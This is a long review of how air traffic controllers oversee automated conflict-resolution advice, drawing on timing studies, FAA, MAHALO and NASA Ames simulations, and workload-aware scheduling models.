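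The times that Cardosi and colleagues measured vary less than exponentially distributed times would. Their standard deviations were 8.65 seconds for the controller's review and 5.91 seconds for the message and reply. If all the controller's tasks were that regular, a more general version of the formula would give about 45 seconds at 50% occupancy and 93 seconds at 80%. Real tasks vary more, since a handoff may take a few seconds and an emergency several minutes.

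Controllers also take tasks out of order. A controller who always takes an alert next only has to finish the current task first. At 80% occupancy, with the original assumptions about task lengths and few alerts competing with each other, the average wait drops from 114 seconds to 23, and the alert is dealt with in about 51 seconds. Prioritizing alerts therefore saves far more time on them than reading faster does, provided that the controller notices the alert and sees that it is urgent. Other tasks wait longer. Bunched traffic lengthens waits again, because several aircraft reaching a crossing point together can produce several conflicts at once, even in an hour when average traffic is modest.

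Reviews also add to occupancy. At 20 alerts an hour, the rate in the later 1992 study, reviews of 17.7 seconds each would take up about 10% of the hour. If other work already took 70%, the reviews would raise the simple formula's average from 95 seconds to over 140. The increase would be smaller if reading the advice replaced some of the controller's own problem-solving, as designers hope.

### A model that reserves the controller's time

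Software could avoid much of this queue by timing its advice to suit the controller. Chen, Ren and colleagues propose such a method, developed at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, in *Conflict Detection and Resolution Considering Human–Machine and Air–Ground Interaction* (2025). They argue that most conflict-resolution software assumes that aircraft follow advice instantly.

The software goes through the flights in the order in which they entered the sector. If a flight conflicts with one that entered earlier, the later flight has to give way. The software looks for a detour with two turns, one away from the original route and one back towards the sector exit. The controller therefore makes one decision and gives two instructions.

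For each detour, the software reserves three periods in the controller's schedule: 2.76 seconds for the decision and 17.74 seconds for each of two messages. The periods must come in that order and may not overlap each other or any period already reserved for another flight. Each message period begins 9.9 seconds before the planned turn and ends 7.84 seconds after it, because the pilot may turn early or late. The software rules out a detour that would keep the aircraft apart if the controller has no free slot to deliver it.

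The software weighs delay against robustness when choosing among the remaining detours. It divides the airspace into squares 5 nautical miles wide and checks how far the second turning point could shift without causing a conflict. It can therefore choose a somewhat longer detour with free squares all around that turning point over a shorter one that works only if the pilot turns at exactly the right place.

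The software updates its predictions and advice every 5 seconds. If an aircraft has passed a turning point without turning, the software assumes that it will turn immediately and shifts the rest of the predicted path to match. It first looks for a new solution close to the previous one and starts a full search only if that fails. The method is a rule-based search, but a system trained on data could reserve time in the same way.

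Chen and colleagues tested it in fast-time simulation, which runs faster than real time and without human participants. The simulated sector was a square 100 nautical miles on each side, with one flight level and four routes, two in each direction across the square. Between 40 and 160 flights an hour entered at 450 to 490 knots. The researchers generated 100 random hours of traffic at each density and drew the controller's decision and communication times from probability distributions.

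The software resolved all conflicts at 60 flights an hour, which the researchers describe as twice the highest density observed in real operations. At 160 flights an hour, its success rate was up to 24.3% lower than that of a version that ignored the controller's workload. The success rate is the share of all flights left without an unresolved conflict, including flights that never needed a detour. The version that ignored workload also assumed that every step took exactly as long as planned, so the gap reflects both the controller's limited time and the allowance for uncertainty.

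No update took longer than 1.68 seconds even in the heaviest traffic, so computing speed was not the obstacle. The reserved periods filled up to 79.8% of the controller's time, but the actual work took less than 49.1%. Much of the difference arises because each reservation allows for a slow response, and the response is usually quicker. The gaps left in the schedule were often too short for another reservation. Chen and colleagues suggest starting the next task as soon as the previous one finishes, which should recover some of the lost time.

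### Replacing the 2.31 seconds

The model's most doubtful input is the decision time. Chen and colleagues took the mean of its distribution, 2.31 seconds, from a 2010 paper by Y. Shang-wen and H. Ming-hua on conflict probability and controllers' reaction times. Reacting to a signal is a much smaller task than checking a detour against the surrounding traffic. The 1992 average for an advisory was 17.7 seconds, and most of those advisories were simpler than two linked turns.

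A detour requires one decision and two messages, and the messages average 9.9 seconds each in the model. If the decision takes 2.31 seconds, the total is 22.1 seconds, and a controller who did nothing else could handle about 163 detours an hour. If the decision takes 17.7 seconds, the total rises to 37.5 seconds and the maximum falls to about 96 detours an hour.

The 17.74 seconds that the model reserves for each message coincidentally matches, to the second decimal, the mean review time measured in 1992. But the model's figure is the upper end of the expected range for talking to the pilot, while the 1992 figure is the average time spent judging advice before any talking begins. A reader who confused the two might think that the model already allows for a realistic review.

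The reservations can be tested in the same way. Each detour reserves 38.2 seconds, so the 79.8% of the hour reserved at the peak corresponds to about 75 detours. If reviews took 17.7 seconds on average, the actual work for those detours would fill about 78% of the hour instead of about 46%. If the software also reserved 30 seconds, the 95th percentile from 1992, for each decision, it would need 136% of the hour, making the schedule for the heaviest traffic impossible. The result at 60 flights an hour might still hold, because not every flight needs a detour, but checking that would require a new run of the model.

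Controllers probably left the text unread for part of the 17.7 seconds, so the substituted figure probably overstates how long a review occupies them, though the delay to the aircraft is the same. A controller might also judge a well-drawn detour several minutes ahead faster than a line of text in a last-minute alert. Better graphics seem unlikely to bring the time down to 2.31 seconds, but no measurement with this software rules it out.

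Rejected advice would lower the maximum further. The simulated controller accepts every detour, whereas the controllers in 1992 rejected about a quarter of the manoeuvres they judged. If the software had to replace every rejected detour, and each rejection took as long as an acceptance, the maximum would fall from 96 detours an hour to about 83. At either rate, the controller would have no time for check-ins, handoffs, pilots' requests or calls to other sectors.

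### What a simulated controller leaves out

Fast-time simulation is good at identifying schedules that cannot work. If the necessary tasks take more than an hour of work per hour, the controller has to drop or shorten some of them, and a designer can learn this without building a control room. When the tasks do fit, the simulation is much weaker evidence that the schedule will work in practice, because the simulated controller starts every task on time and carries it out as planned.

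Such a model represents human behaviour only through numbers the researchers choose. Chen and colleagues use the same distributions of decision and communication times at every traffic density. They cite earlier research that found no significant effect of density or complexity on communication time, and assume the same is true of decision time. The simulation therefore can't show whether controllers slow down in heavy traffic, or speed up by approving advice they have barely read. It also doesn't distinguish a 2-second approval after a careful look from a 2-second approval without one.

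The simulated sector also leaves out much of what makes checking hard. All the aircraft stay at one level, turn instantly and keep a constant speed. There is no climbing or descending traffic to check, but conflicts also can't be solved by changing an aircraft's level. A real controller's workload could therefore be higher or lower than in the simulation.

The 5-second updates could also cause a problem during longer reviews. A controller who decides in 2.31 seconds will usually finish before the next update, but the software updates its advice at least three times during a 17.7-second review. Searching near the previous solution should keep most changes small, but even a small shift in the second turning point may bring the detour closer to an aircraft that the controller has already checked. Tests with people would be needed to find out whether controllers notice the change, restart the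 check or approve a different path from the one they examined.

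## Experiments on accepting and rejecting advice under pressure

Controllers who run out of time before they finish checking an advisory can approve it on trust, which is a mistake if the advice is bad, or reject it and solve the conflict themselves, which wastes a good solution if the advice is sound. An experiment may be able to detect only one of these errors.

Researchers can measure whether controllers approve bad advice and reject good advice only if they include both kinds and know which is which. They also need response times or eye movements to assess whether a controller checked the advice, because someone who looks carefully can still reach the wrong verdict. To isolate the effect of time pressure, they have to give controllers less time in some runs than in others while keeping the traffic the same. None of the controller experiments below does all of this.

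The overall rejection rate can be a misleading measure of oversight, because a controller can reject many advisories without checking any of them. Suppose 5 of every 100 advisories are bad. A controller who approves everything lets all 5 through. A controller who is too busy to check and rejects a quarter of the advisories at random stops, on average, about one bad advisory and 24 good ones, and nearly 4 bad ones still get through.

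### Aids that miss conflicts

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman had experienced controllers manage simulated traffic with and without software that pointed out conflicts. Pilots in the simulation could choose their own routes. When the software was reliable, the controllers performed better with it and reported less mental effort. In a second experiment, the software was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

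That software did not recommend manoeuvres, so the controllers could not approve a bad one. They could still wrongly assume that aircraft were safely apart because no alert had appeared. In both errors, the controller relies on the software instead of checking, but the second may be harder to avoid because nothing appears on the screen to prompt a check.

An FAA simulation of a conflict probe suggests how such reliance might develop. *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) compared runs in which the probe's alerts appeared only on the planning controller's display with runs in which they also appeared on the radar controller's. Eight controllers each worked a busy sector alone and used the probe only when its alerts were on the radar display. In those runs, the average time they took to correct a poor altitude clearance after giving it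 fell by more than half.

Observers' ratings, however, suggested that the controllers were less aware of the traffic when the alerts were on the radar display, because they reacted to the alerts instead of finding conflicts themselves. This is weaker evidence than the faster corrections, because the observers could see which display the controllers had. But the two findings are consistent, since a controller who waits for alerts will correct mistakes quickly as long as the probe catches them, but may do worse than before when it doesn't.

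The experiment also had set-up errors. The researchers had planned to vary the settings that determine how reliable the alerts are, but the settings stayed fixed, and the analysis covers only 6 of each controller's 12 runs. As a result, the controllers worked with poor alerts more often than intended. They still used them, and were willing to accept alerts less reliable than those of the system then in service. All eight controllers belonged to the national user team for the FAA's en-route computer system, so they may have been more tolerant of an unfinished tool than other controllers would be.

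### An aid that ranks solutions

The later FAA simulation of resolution advisories, on which Meyer and Terrace worked, tested a very different tool from the one in the 1992 timing study. *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013) describes software that offered solutions when a controller clicked on an aircraft's label. One menu ranked up to six solutions for the two aircraft in conflict, such as a five-degree turn for one or a descent for the other, and the controller could take any of them or none.

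Twelve controllers worked in pairs, with a radar controller and a planning controller for each of two high-altitude sectors. In some runs neither controller had the advice, in others only the planning controller had it, and in the rest both did. In every run, traffic rose over 50 minutes from 33% to 150% of the number of aircraft at which the FAA flags a sector as possibly overloaded.

Controllers who didn't receive the advice still had menus that used colour to show which levels, headings and speeds would cause a conflict. They could pick a solution and have the software check it, so the experiment compared software that only checks a controller's solution with software that also proposes one.

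To measure the effect, Hah and colleagues first ran the traffic with nobody separating the aircraft and identified 22 pairs that would lose separation unless a controller stepped in. The table shows what happened to these conflicts in the test runs. The last row also includes four pairs that would lose separation only if a controller cleared one of the aircraft to climb or descend at the wrong moment.

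| | No advice | Planning controller only | Both controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first handoff request to first change of path | 10.3 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| Time left before the predicted loss of separation at the last change made while still in conflict | 6.4 minutes | 9.0 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| Share of conflicts that came within 6 minutes and 6 miles of each other, as predicted by the probe | 62% | 24% | 23% |

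Controllers acted two minutes or more earlier with the advice, when they had time for a slow check. The main doubt is that they could have learned where the conflicts would occur, because every test run used the same traffic with new call signs. Varying the order of the conditions should spread this advantage across the conditions, but conflicts that controllers half remember are easier to solve early than new ones.

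The effect on safety is less clear. The aircraft in these pairs lost separation four times, twice without the advice and twice when only the planning controller had it. These are too few cases to compare. According to the report's summary, the advice also reduced short-term conflict alerts, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Planning controllers spent an average of 5.4 seconds in a menu with advice, compared with 4.0 seconds in the ordinary menu. For radar controllers, the times were 4.4 and 3.5 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. A controller may have studied the traffic for half a minute before opening the menu, so these times can't replace the 17.7-second review time from 1992.

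The software sometimes gave plainly wrong advice, ranking a forbidden level first. Westbound flights at these levels normally use even thousands of feet and eastbound flights odd ones, but the software did not apply this rule. Controllers noticed and chose another level. In one recorded case, a controller opened the advice, moved to the altitude menu after 13.5 seconds, chose 40,000 feet at 20.9 seconds and sent the clearance at 32.1 seconds. Hah and colleagues estimate that a correct first suggestion would have saved about 20 seconds.

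Controllers therefore reject bad advice in a busy simulation, at least when the fault is as obvious as a wrong level, which they can spot just by knowing which way the aircraft is heading. Their success at this doesn't predict whether they would spot a turn that leads to a conflict with a third aircraft six minutes later, because that requires projecting several paths.

All the controllers rated the advice as useful, but some said it was less useful when they were very busy. Most thought the menus held too much information and took too many steps. Radar controllers opened the speed menu less in the third quarter of the run than the general trend would suggest, and Hah and colleagues think they probably went back to typing commands because traffic was too heavy. If so, the controllers worked without the advice in those minutes, neither accepting nor rejecting it, as the controllers in 1992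 often did.

### Turning down one's own solution

Controllers solve conflicts in different ways, which can lead them to reject a sound advisory. Hilburn, Westin and Borst coined the term strategic conformance for how closely a machine's solution and the reasoning behind it match those of the individual user. An advisory to turn the northern aircraft right would conform well for a controller who always does that, but poorly for one who prefers to turn the other aircraft.

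In their first experiment, part of a project called MUFASA, Westin, Borst and Hilburn had sixteen controllers solve conflicts by hand and later gave them advisories based on their own solutions, disguised so they would not recognise them. The controllers, who thought the advice came from automation, accepted it more often and responded faster than when it followed a different style. But they still rejected 25% of the advisories based on their own solutions, according to *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

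Some of the advisories were exact copies of what the controller had done, and others were averages of a pattern seen over several attempts. A controller who rejected an average may have rejected a turn he had never given. The 25% rejection rate therefore covers advice in the controller's own style, and the rate for exact copies alone could be higher or lower.

To find out why controllers had rejected this advice, Westin and colleagues ran a follow-up with fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees just starting on-the-job training. In the first week, each solved the same right-angle conflict four times, with other scenarios in between so that they wouldn't recognise it. In the third week, they faced it again with advice that followed either their own pattern of solutions or a colleague's.

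The first week showed that a controller's own solution is hard to define. Turning aircraft A behind B gives much the same result as turning B in front of A, but the instruction goes to a different pilot. The researchers tried four definitions of "the same solution", and ten of the fourteen controllers were fully consistent under at least one of them. Seven consistently had A pass behind B. When asked how they preferred to solve the conflict, none of the fourteen chose that arrangement, and four chose the opposite. Software that copies what controllers do may therefore give advice they wouldn't recognise as their own.

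In the third week, the trainees rejected 4 of 18 advisories in their own style (22%, close to the original 25%) and 6 of 18 in a colleague's. This difference of two advisories is not statistically significant. The experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 regardless of style.

The 19 out of 20 need not reflect blind trust, because the controllers had good grounds for accepting the advice. The researchers had told everyone that it would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. The controllers also generally gave high ratings for their agreement with the advice, although two of those who answered a questionnaire agreed that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. One participant remarked that there was no reason to distrust it. Because the advice was guaranteed to be safe, approving it unchecked carried no risk, and neither group's results show what the controllers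 would have done with a dangerous advisory.

To test whether controllers are biased against machines, Westin and colleagues also labelled some advice as coming from a controller and some as coming from automation. The label made no visible difference to acceptance, although the sample was too small to settle the matter. The researchers suspect the original rejections came from ordinary variation in how people solve conflicts, or from copying the wrong pattern.

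If that is right, many of the rejections were probably not failures of oversight. A controller who replaces one safe turn with another loses a little time and perhaps some efficiency. The lost time would matter more with a minute left, because a controller who starts again may not finish.

Westin and colleagues acknowledge that conformance also has a drawback for oversight, because software that copies a controller will sometimes copy the controller's mistakes. Controllers will have difficulty catching errors they would have made themselves. Accepting familiar advice faster is a benefit if the advice is sound, but controllers may be faster because they check less, and response times alone can't show whether they do.

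### Personalised AI in the MAHALO trials

MAHALO, a European research project, tested the same idea with machine learning. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) reports trials with 34 controllers, with results based on 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The project's guidelines, *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), give the total as 35 in one place and 36 in another.

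Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, the same controllers supervised software that handled routine tasks and proposed a turn for each conflict. The turn could come from a model of that controller's own habits, from a model of the whole group, or from one that ignored the controllers' habits and looked for safe paths with little detour. The researchers also varied the explanation:

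- The simplest display showed only a line for the proposed heading.
- The middle one added a diagram of which headings and speeds would cause a conflict.
- The fullest one also had a short text, which included the distance at which the two aircraft should pass.

The personal models were less intelligent than the word "AI" suggests. Six solutions per conflict were too few to train them, so the researchers built them from consistent patterns they found in each controller's solutions. Only the group model was successfully trained on the controllers' data. A tool that learned each controller's style in service would need much more data. Most controllers in the trials also varied in which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it, and how far apart they kept the two aircraft.

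Personalising the advice had mixed effects. In one of the two Italian scenarios, controllers agreed most with the optimised advice and tended to accept it unchanged, but often adjusted the personal advice, which was modelled on themselves. In one Swedish scenario, controllers preferred the personal and group advice to the optimised advice, and in the other they liked the group advice least.

The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy it appeared about 20 seconds into the scenario, with a target separation of 6 to 8 miles between the aircraft. In Sweden it appeared after 96 to 114 seconds, later than most of the personal advice, with a target of more than 10 miles. The Swedish controllers may have disliked the wide spacing, or may already have chosen a solution when the advice arrived. The trials can't separate these explanations, but Cocchioni and colleagues recommend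 that advice arrive before the controller has decided what to do.

The distance between the aircraft mattered a great deal. Westin and colleagues compared controllers whose usual spacing was close to that of the optimised advice with those who usually left more or less room. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, the first group typically left the proposed spacing unchanged, while the second typically changed it by 2.6 miles. These controllers used the information in the explanation, and many overrode the software because of it.

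The researchers varied the style and explanation of the advice but not its correctness, so the trials could not show whether controllers would have rejected unsafe advice. Conditions were also easier than in a busy sector. Software did the routine work, instructions went by data link, and the simulation paused after each response while the controller filled in ratings.

Newer tests with AI have not filled this gap. In 2026, Carvell and colleagues tested how well AI agents control traffic themselves, not how well a busy controller judges the agents' advice.

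### Whether explanations are worth their reading time

In MAHALO, explanations had no significant overall effect on whether controllers accepted advice, though the data leaned towards less acceptance with more explanation. Designers usually expect explanations to increase acceptance, but Westin and colleagues argue that this result is not a failure. An explanation should help the controller decide whether the advice suits the situation, which sometimes means rejecting it. For example, if the text shows that the software aims for a spacing the controller dislikes, the controller has a reason to change the turn.

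Cocchioni and colleagues take the view that a controller with a minute to spare can't use it for reading. They write that controllers in time-critical situations generally want any workable solution, and that the intended spacing would be enough information. They ran the trials, but didn't test this judgement by shortening the time available.

The measured delays from showing more information are small. In MAHALO, the amount of explanation had no significant effect on response time. In the earlier Swedish follow-up, trainees judging advice in a colleague's style took a median of 10.2 seconds with a simple display and 13.3 seconds with a richer one, which was also not a significant difference. The trainees found the richer display more cluttered, but much better for understanding why the software had suggested a solution.

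If the three-second delay is real, it matters only when time is already short. At 20 advisories an hour, it would add about one minute of work, and it is negligible for a conflict eight minutes away. But in the head-on encounter above, a slow response left only six seconds to spare for the turn, and reading the extra information would use half of them. The follow-up's simulator also ran at twice normal speed, so if the researchers measured the delay in real time, the simulated aircraft flew for six seconds during it.

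This favours a full explanation for early advice and a very short one for late advice. However, the intended spacing alone is a poor basis for checking late advice, because it doesn't show whether the pilot will turn in time or whether a third aircraft is in the way. A drawing of the predicted paths would help more with the third aircraft.

Cocchioni and colleagues go further and conclude that transparency is unnecessary as long as the system is doing the right thing. This may be true for acceptance, but the argument is circular when applied to oversight, because the controller is there to check whether the system is doing the right thing. A persuasive explanation could even make oversight worse, since good explanations can conceal a machine's errors, according to earlier research cited in the Swedish follow-up. An explanation helps oversight only if controllers who see it reject more bad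 advice, so experiments must include bad advice to test whether it helps.

### Shorter deadlines and heavier traffic

In *Automation Reliance Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice and Keller varied how long people had to make decisions and found that those with less time relied more on the automated aid. The participants were not controllers, and the task was not air traffic control.

This result suggests that controllers under time pressure may also approve advice without checking it, but the size of the effect is probably different for them. A controller has usually been watching the aircraft before an advisory appears and may already have a plan. Carrying out that plan is then the quickest option, so time pressure could also lead controllers to ignore more good advice. Participants without the training to solve the problem alone have less reason to ignore advice.

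Relying more on an aid can also be the right choice. If hurried people are right 80% of the time and the aid is right 95% of the time, people get better results by following the aid than by deciding for themselves in a hurry. The harm is concentrated in the 5% of cases where the aid is wrong, because the person is the last safeguard and has stopped checking the aid's advice.

The controller experiments did not vary the time allowed for judging the same advice:

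| Experiment | Source of pressure | Could it reveal approval of bad advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Hah and colleagues | Traffic rose from 33% to 150% of the alert level during each run | Partly; some suggested levels broke a rule |
| Willems and colleagues | Traffic rose and fell between 33% and 125% of that level | No; the probe gave alerts, not solutions |
| Westin and colleagues, Swedish follow-up | Simulator at double speed in every run | No; participants knew that the advice was safe |
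| Westin and colleagues, MAHALO | Not varied | No; the correctness of the advice was not varied |

Raising traffic, as NASA also did in its control-room tests, is a realistic way to put controllers under pressure, but besides leaving less time for each decision, it creates more conflicts, a more crowded display and more radio calls. In the 2013 simulation, the heaviest traffic also always came late in the run, when the controllers were more tired. If they ignored the advice at that point, any of these factors could have been the cause.

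The FAA has since varied the time directly, though only for conflict alerts, which don't recommend an action. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes an eight-week simulation that shortened the alerts' look-ahead time, mainly out of concern about nuisance alerts near airports. Until then, the agency had no hard data on which to base a change in the timing. A similar experiment with advisories could show controllers the same conflict six minutes, three minutes and 90 seconds ahead, and include a few advisories that recommend turns into other traffic. It would show whether less time makes controllers approve more bad advice, reject more good advice, or stop looking at the advice altogether.

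## Simulated control rooms with two and three times the traffic

NASA's Ames Research Center in California instead put controllers under pressure by giving them two or three times the normal number of aircraft per sector. From 2007, its researchers ran a series of simulations to see how much of the separation work software could take over if US traffic grew as forecasters then expected. In the early runs, a person had to approve each resolution. In most of the later ones, the software sent its resolutions without approval and left the remaining work to the controller.

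Conflicts increase faster than traffic because each added aircraft can conflict with all the others. Homola (2008), in *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels*, planned his scenarios on the rule that conflicts rise with the square of the number of aircraft. Under this rule, doubling the traffic produces four times as many conflicts, and tripling it produces nine times as many. With triple the traffic, a controller who approves every resolution would have nine times as many approvals to give in the same half hour.

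### Approving every resolution

Homola's master's thesis describes the first simulation, in 2007. The nine paid participants were less expert than those in most of the studies above. Four were retired controllers with more than 20 years' experience, four were pilots who had recently finished a university aviation programme, and one was a student preparing to apply for controller training. Each worked two combined high-altitude sectors for 30 minutes at a time, with about 30, 60 or 90 aircraft.

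The researchers removed almost everything from the job except solving conflicts. Software found the conflicts up to 12 minutes ahead, and the researchers told participants to trust it completely. Participants sent instructions by data link and had no handoffs or radio calls. A conflict dropped off their list when two minutes were left, and they moved on to the next one.

In manual mode, participants drew a new route or chose a new level on the screen, and the software checked it for conflicts. In interactive mode, they could also request a resolution from an algorithm by Heinz Erzberger, co-author of the short-range method described earlier, and then send, change or cancel it. This is management by consent, except that the controller has to request the resolution. In fully automated mode, the algorithm worked alone.

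| | Current traffic | Double | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts planned per run | 6 to 8 | About 32 | 61 or 73 |
| Losses of separation per run, manual | 0.06 | 1.81 | 28.19 |
| Losses of separation per run, interactive | 0.06 | 0.56 | 4.13 |
| Losses of separation per run, fully automated | 0 | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| Average workload (1 to 7), manual | 1.1 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Average workload (1 to 7), interactive | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
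| Peak workload during the run, manual | 1.4 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Peak workload during the run, interactive | 1.1 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

At triple traffic, participants working manually lost separation nearly once a minute. Four times, a participant gave up during one of these runs. One retired controller quit both attempts, and Homola had to leave that person out of the figures for losses and average workload. The 28.19 figure therefore excludes someone who found the traffic too much to handle.

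Access to the algorithm reduced losses significantly at double and triple traffic. It also made solutions less disruptive. At triple traffic, the average sideways detour was 5.7 nautical miles, compared with 11.6 in manual mode. But as Homola says, four losses in half an hour is still far too many for live operations.

The fully automated runs offer a rough test of what the person added. If participants were catching the algorithm's mistakes, there should have been fewer losses when they approved its resolutions than when it worked alone. There were fewer at double traffic (an average of 0.56 against 1.00) but more at triple traffic (4.13 against 3.50). Participants' checks may have helped only when they had time for them. The comparison is weak, however, because the algorithm ran each scenario only once, so its averages come from two runs per traffic level. It also waited until eight minutes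 before a predicted loss to act, while participants could start at 12 minutes. That alone might explain their better result at double traffic.

Homola does not report response times, but the number of resolutions limits how long they could have been. At triple traffic, participants in interactive mode attempted an average of 109 resolutions per run, more than the number of planned conflicts, probably because some solutions created new conflicts or needed a second attempt. If participants worked on one resolution at a time, each took at most about 16 seconds on average, including noticing the conflict, asking for advice, judging it and sending it. The controllers in 1992 took 17.7 seconds just to notice, read and judge a line of text. The same calculation gives a maximum average of 29 seconds at double traffic and about four minutes at current traffic.

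Sixteen seconds may have been enough for a proper look. The advice appeared as a route on the map, the software had already checked it against the other aircraft, and participants had nothing else to do. How they used the advice gives more reason for concern:

| Interactive mode | Current traffic | Double | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that used the algorithm | 73% | 86% | 96% |
| Suggested resolutions that participants changed | 9% | 7% | 3% |
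| Rated acceptability of the suggestions (1 to 7) | 6.6 | 6.3 | 5.7 |

As traffic grew, participants relied on the advice more and changed it less, even though they liked it less. Per run, they changed between three and four of 54 suggestions at double traffic and about three of 105 at triple traffic. Homola suspects that they accepted suggestions because they needed to save time, and that frustration with the heavy traffic lowered their ratings. If so, their approval at triple traffic had become partly a formality. But they may also have reasonably decided that a safe but inelegant route was good enough when six other conflicts were waiting. The study included no deliberately bad advice, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

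Like the software in the FAA's 2013 simulation, the algorithm didn't apply the rule about odd and even levels when it changed an aircraft's level. A careful controller might have objected to this, but we can't tell from the counts of changed suggestions how often Homola's participants accepted a wrong level.

The workload ratings would be a poor basis for staffing a real sector. In an earlier Ames simulation, participants who performed many of the normal duties at current traffic levels rated their workload at nearly 4 out of 7 on average, while Homola's participants gave about 1 at the same level. The average of 2.9 at triple traffic therefore shows only that people can tolerate approving resolutions at that rate when they do nothing else, not that they could also manage handoffs, pilots' requests and calls to other sectors.

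### Passing on only the exceptions

If a controller has no time to approve every resolution, the software can send the resolutions it finds without approval and leave the remaining conflicts to the controller. *Human/automation response strategies in tactical conflict situations* (Homola, Mercer and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulation of this approach at double and triple traffic. The simulation focused on unusual events and on tactical conflicts, in which a loss of separation is only a few minutes away. In some runs, a second program, the Tactical Separation Assisted Flight Environment (TSAFE), helped controllers with tactical conflicts by calculating quick heading changes.

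*A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) reports that the automation resolved 98% of the conflicts it handled further in advance, but a quarter of the tactical conflicts remained unresolved. Controllers dealt with pilots' requests that the software had deferred to them, and their workload was generally low.

If 2% of 72 conflicts reached the controller, one or two would arrive in half an hour, compared with 109 attempted resolutions under consent. The controller would have almost nothing to do for long stretches. But the software would pass on the conflicts it had failed to solve, perhaps with little time left and among aircraft the controller had not been following.

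In early 2010, the Ames researchers ran a third simulation, with more explicit rules for what the software could do alone. The software looked for conflicts up to 12 minutes ahead and sent its resolution directly to the aircraft unless that required a turn of more than 31 degrees or a level change of more than 2,200 feet. For larger manoeuvres, it put a flag in the controller's conflict list, and the controller then worked out a resolution or ran the algorithm again. If the software had found the conflict the full 12 minutes ahead, the controller could have many minutes to do this.

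The rules were different for conflicts that the software detected late. With less than three minutes to go, it calculated a heading change for one or both aircraft, and at two minutes it sent the instruction without waiting for approval. The controller could act first, but had at most a minute to do so.

Even three minutes was too short for the normal planning tool. Prevot, Mercer and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance* that the tool placed the first turn of any new route two minutes ahead of the aircraft, so that the crew had time to receive and load the route. If a controller redrew a route exactly three minutes before a predicted loss of separation and took no time to think, the aircraft would begin to turn with 60 seconds left. That would be too late in the head-on encounter worked through earlier, where a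 30-degree turn had to start about 65 seconds before the loss.

A change of level might still work, but controllers in these situations often had to try several levels in the tool, one after another, before finding a safe one. Prevot and colleagues say this used up valuable time, and they later built a menu that shows at a glance which levels are free.

In the 30-minute runs of the 2010 simulation, at about one and a half and two times current traffic, controllers and software together resolved more than 99% of conflicts. Homola and colleagues link the losses of separation that still occurred to the complexity of particular sectors. At a fixed success rate, losses become more frequent as the number of conflicts grows. If 1% of conflicts end in a loss, there is about one loss every six hours at eight conflicts per half hour, and more than one an hour at 72 conflicts per half hour.

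### Forty-two losses of separation

Longer runs in the same project show most clearly how such a system fails. *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, 2011) describes runs held over four afternoons with fifteen active and recently retired controllers and supervisors. Each run lasted three hours and covered eight high-altitude sectors in the central United States, with one controller in each. Storms grew or faded, and many arriving aircraft had to meet a set time. The busiest sector held up to 62 aircraft, although its normal alert level was 18.

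The scenarios contained 1,450 losses of separation that would have happened if nobody had stepped in. The final count was 42, or one for every 2.3 hours that a controller worked a sector. In eight of these, the aircraft stayed at least 4.5 miles apart. Prevot and colleagues reviewed video of every loss and sometimes assigned it more than one cause:

| Cause | Share of losses |
|---|---|
| The software detected the conflict at the last minute or not at all | 64% |
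| A further conflict arose while an aircraft was off its planned route after a tactical turn | 24% |
| The planned resolution was inadequate | 19% |
| The controller's and the software's resolutions clashed | 12% |
| The controller made an error or misjudged the situation | 12% |
| Someone playing a pilot made a mistake | 5% |

The largest group has little to do with approval, because software that misses a conflict issues no advisory for the controller to approve or veto. Consent and exception would both have failed unless the controller found the conflict unaided.

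At least one aircraft was climbing or descending in 33 of the 42 losses of separation, and 62% of the losses occurred in parts of two sectors with traffic to and from St Louis and Louisville. It is harder to predict when an aircraft will start to descend, and how steeply, than to predict level flight. Prevot and colleagues illustrate a short-term conflict in which an aircraft began its descent unexpectedly early and crossed the paths of two others at different levels.

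A quarter of the losses followed from the emergency measure itself, a tactical turn that takes an aircraft off its planned route and leaves it flying a heading, with no route back. The software can no longer predict the aircraft's path well, so it is more likely to detect the next conflict late, which may require another tactical turn. The controller also has to build a new route for the aircraft, a task controllers called one of their most annoying and time-consuming. One late conflict could therefore lead to others and take up the time needed to deal with them. Prevot and colleagues have since developed software to put these aircraft back on a route.

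In five losses, the controller and the software worked against each other. Some of these clashes may have occurred in the minute before the software sent its turn instruction, when the conflict showed in red on the controller's display and both were preparing a solution. Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues later studied how to hand over responsibility for resolving conflicts in *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team in Simulated NextGen* (2013).

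Prevot and colleagues conclude, reasonably, that most of the losses of separation reflect weaknesses in the automation, not in the controllers. More attentive supervision would not have been enough, because the design left the last safety net to software as well. They suggest that the program should look for aircraft passing somewhat more than 5 miles apart, which would probably have prevented many of the milder losses. This would also flag more aircraft that were never going to lose separation, and controllers or software would have to deal with those.

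### Workload follows the exceptions

Under management by exception, the number of aircraft no longer determined how busy controllers were. In the three-hour runs, controllers could give very different workload ratings to two periods with almost the same traffic if only one had storms. They described periods with few arrival delays and no storms as "dull and boring" and said they never had to step in. They called the workload intense when there were storms and many delayed arrivals.

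Controllers' average rating of time pressure rose from 2.1 to 3.7 out of 7 when many arriving aircraft had to be delayed. Storms increased their mental workload but had no significant effect on time pressure. A single workload score would have hidden this difference, which matters for oversight because a controller can check a difficult case properly if it is not also urgent.

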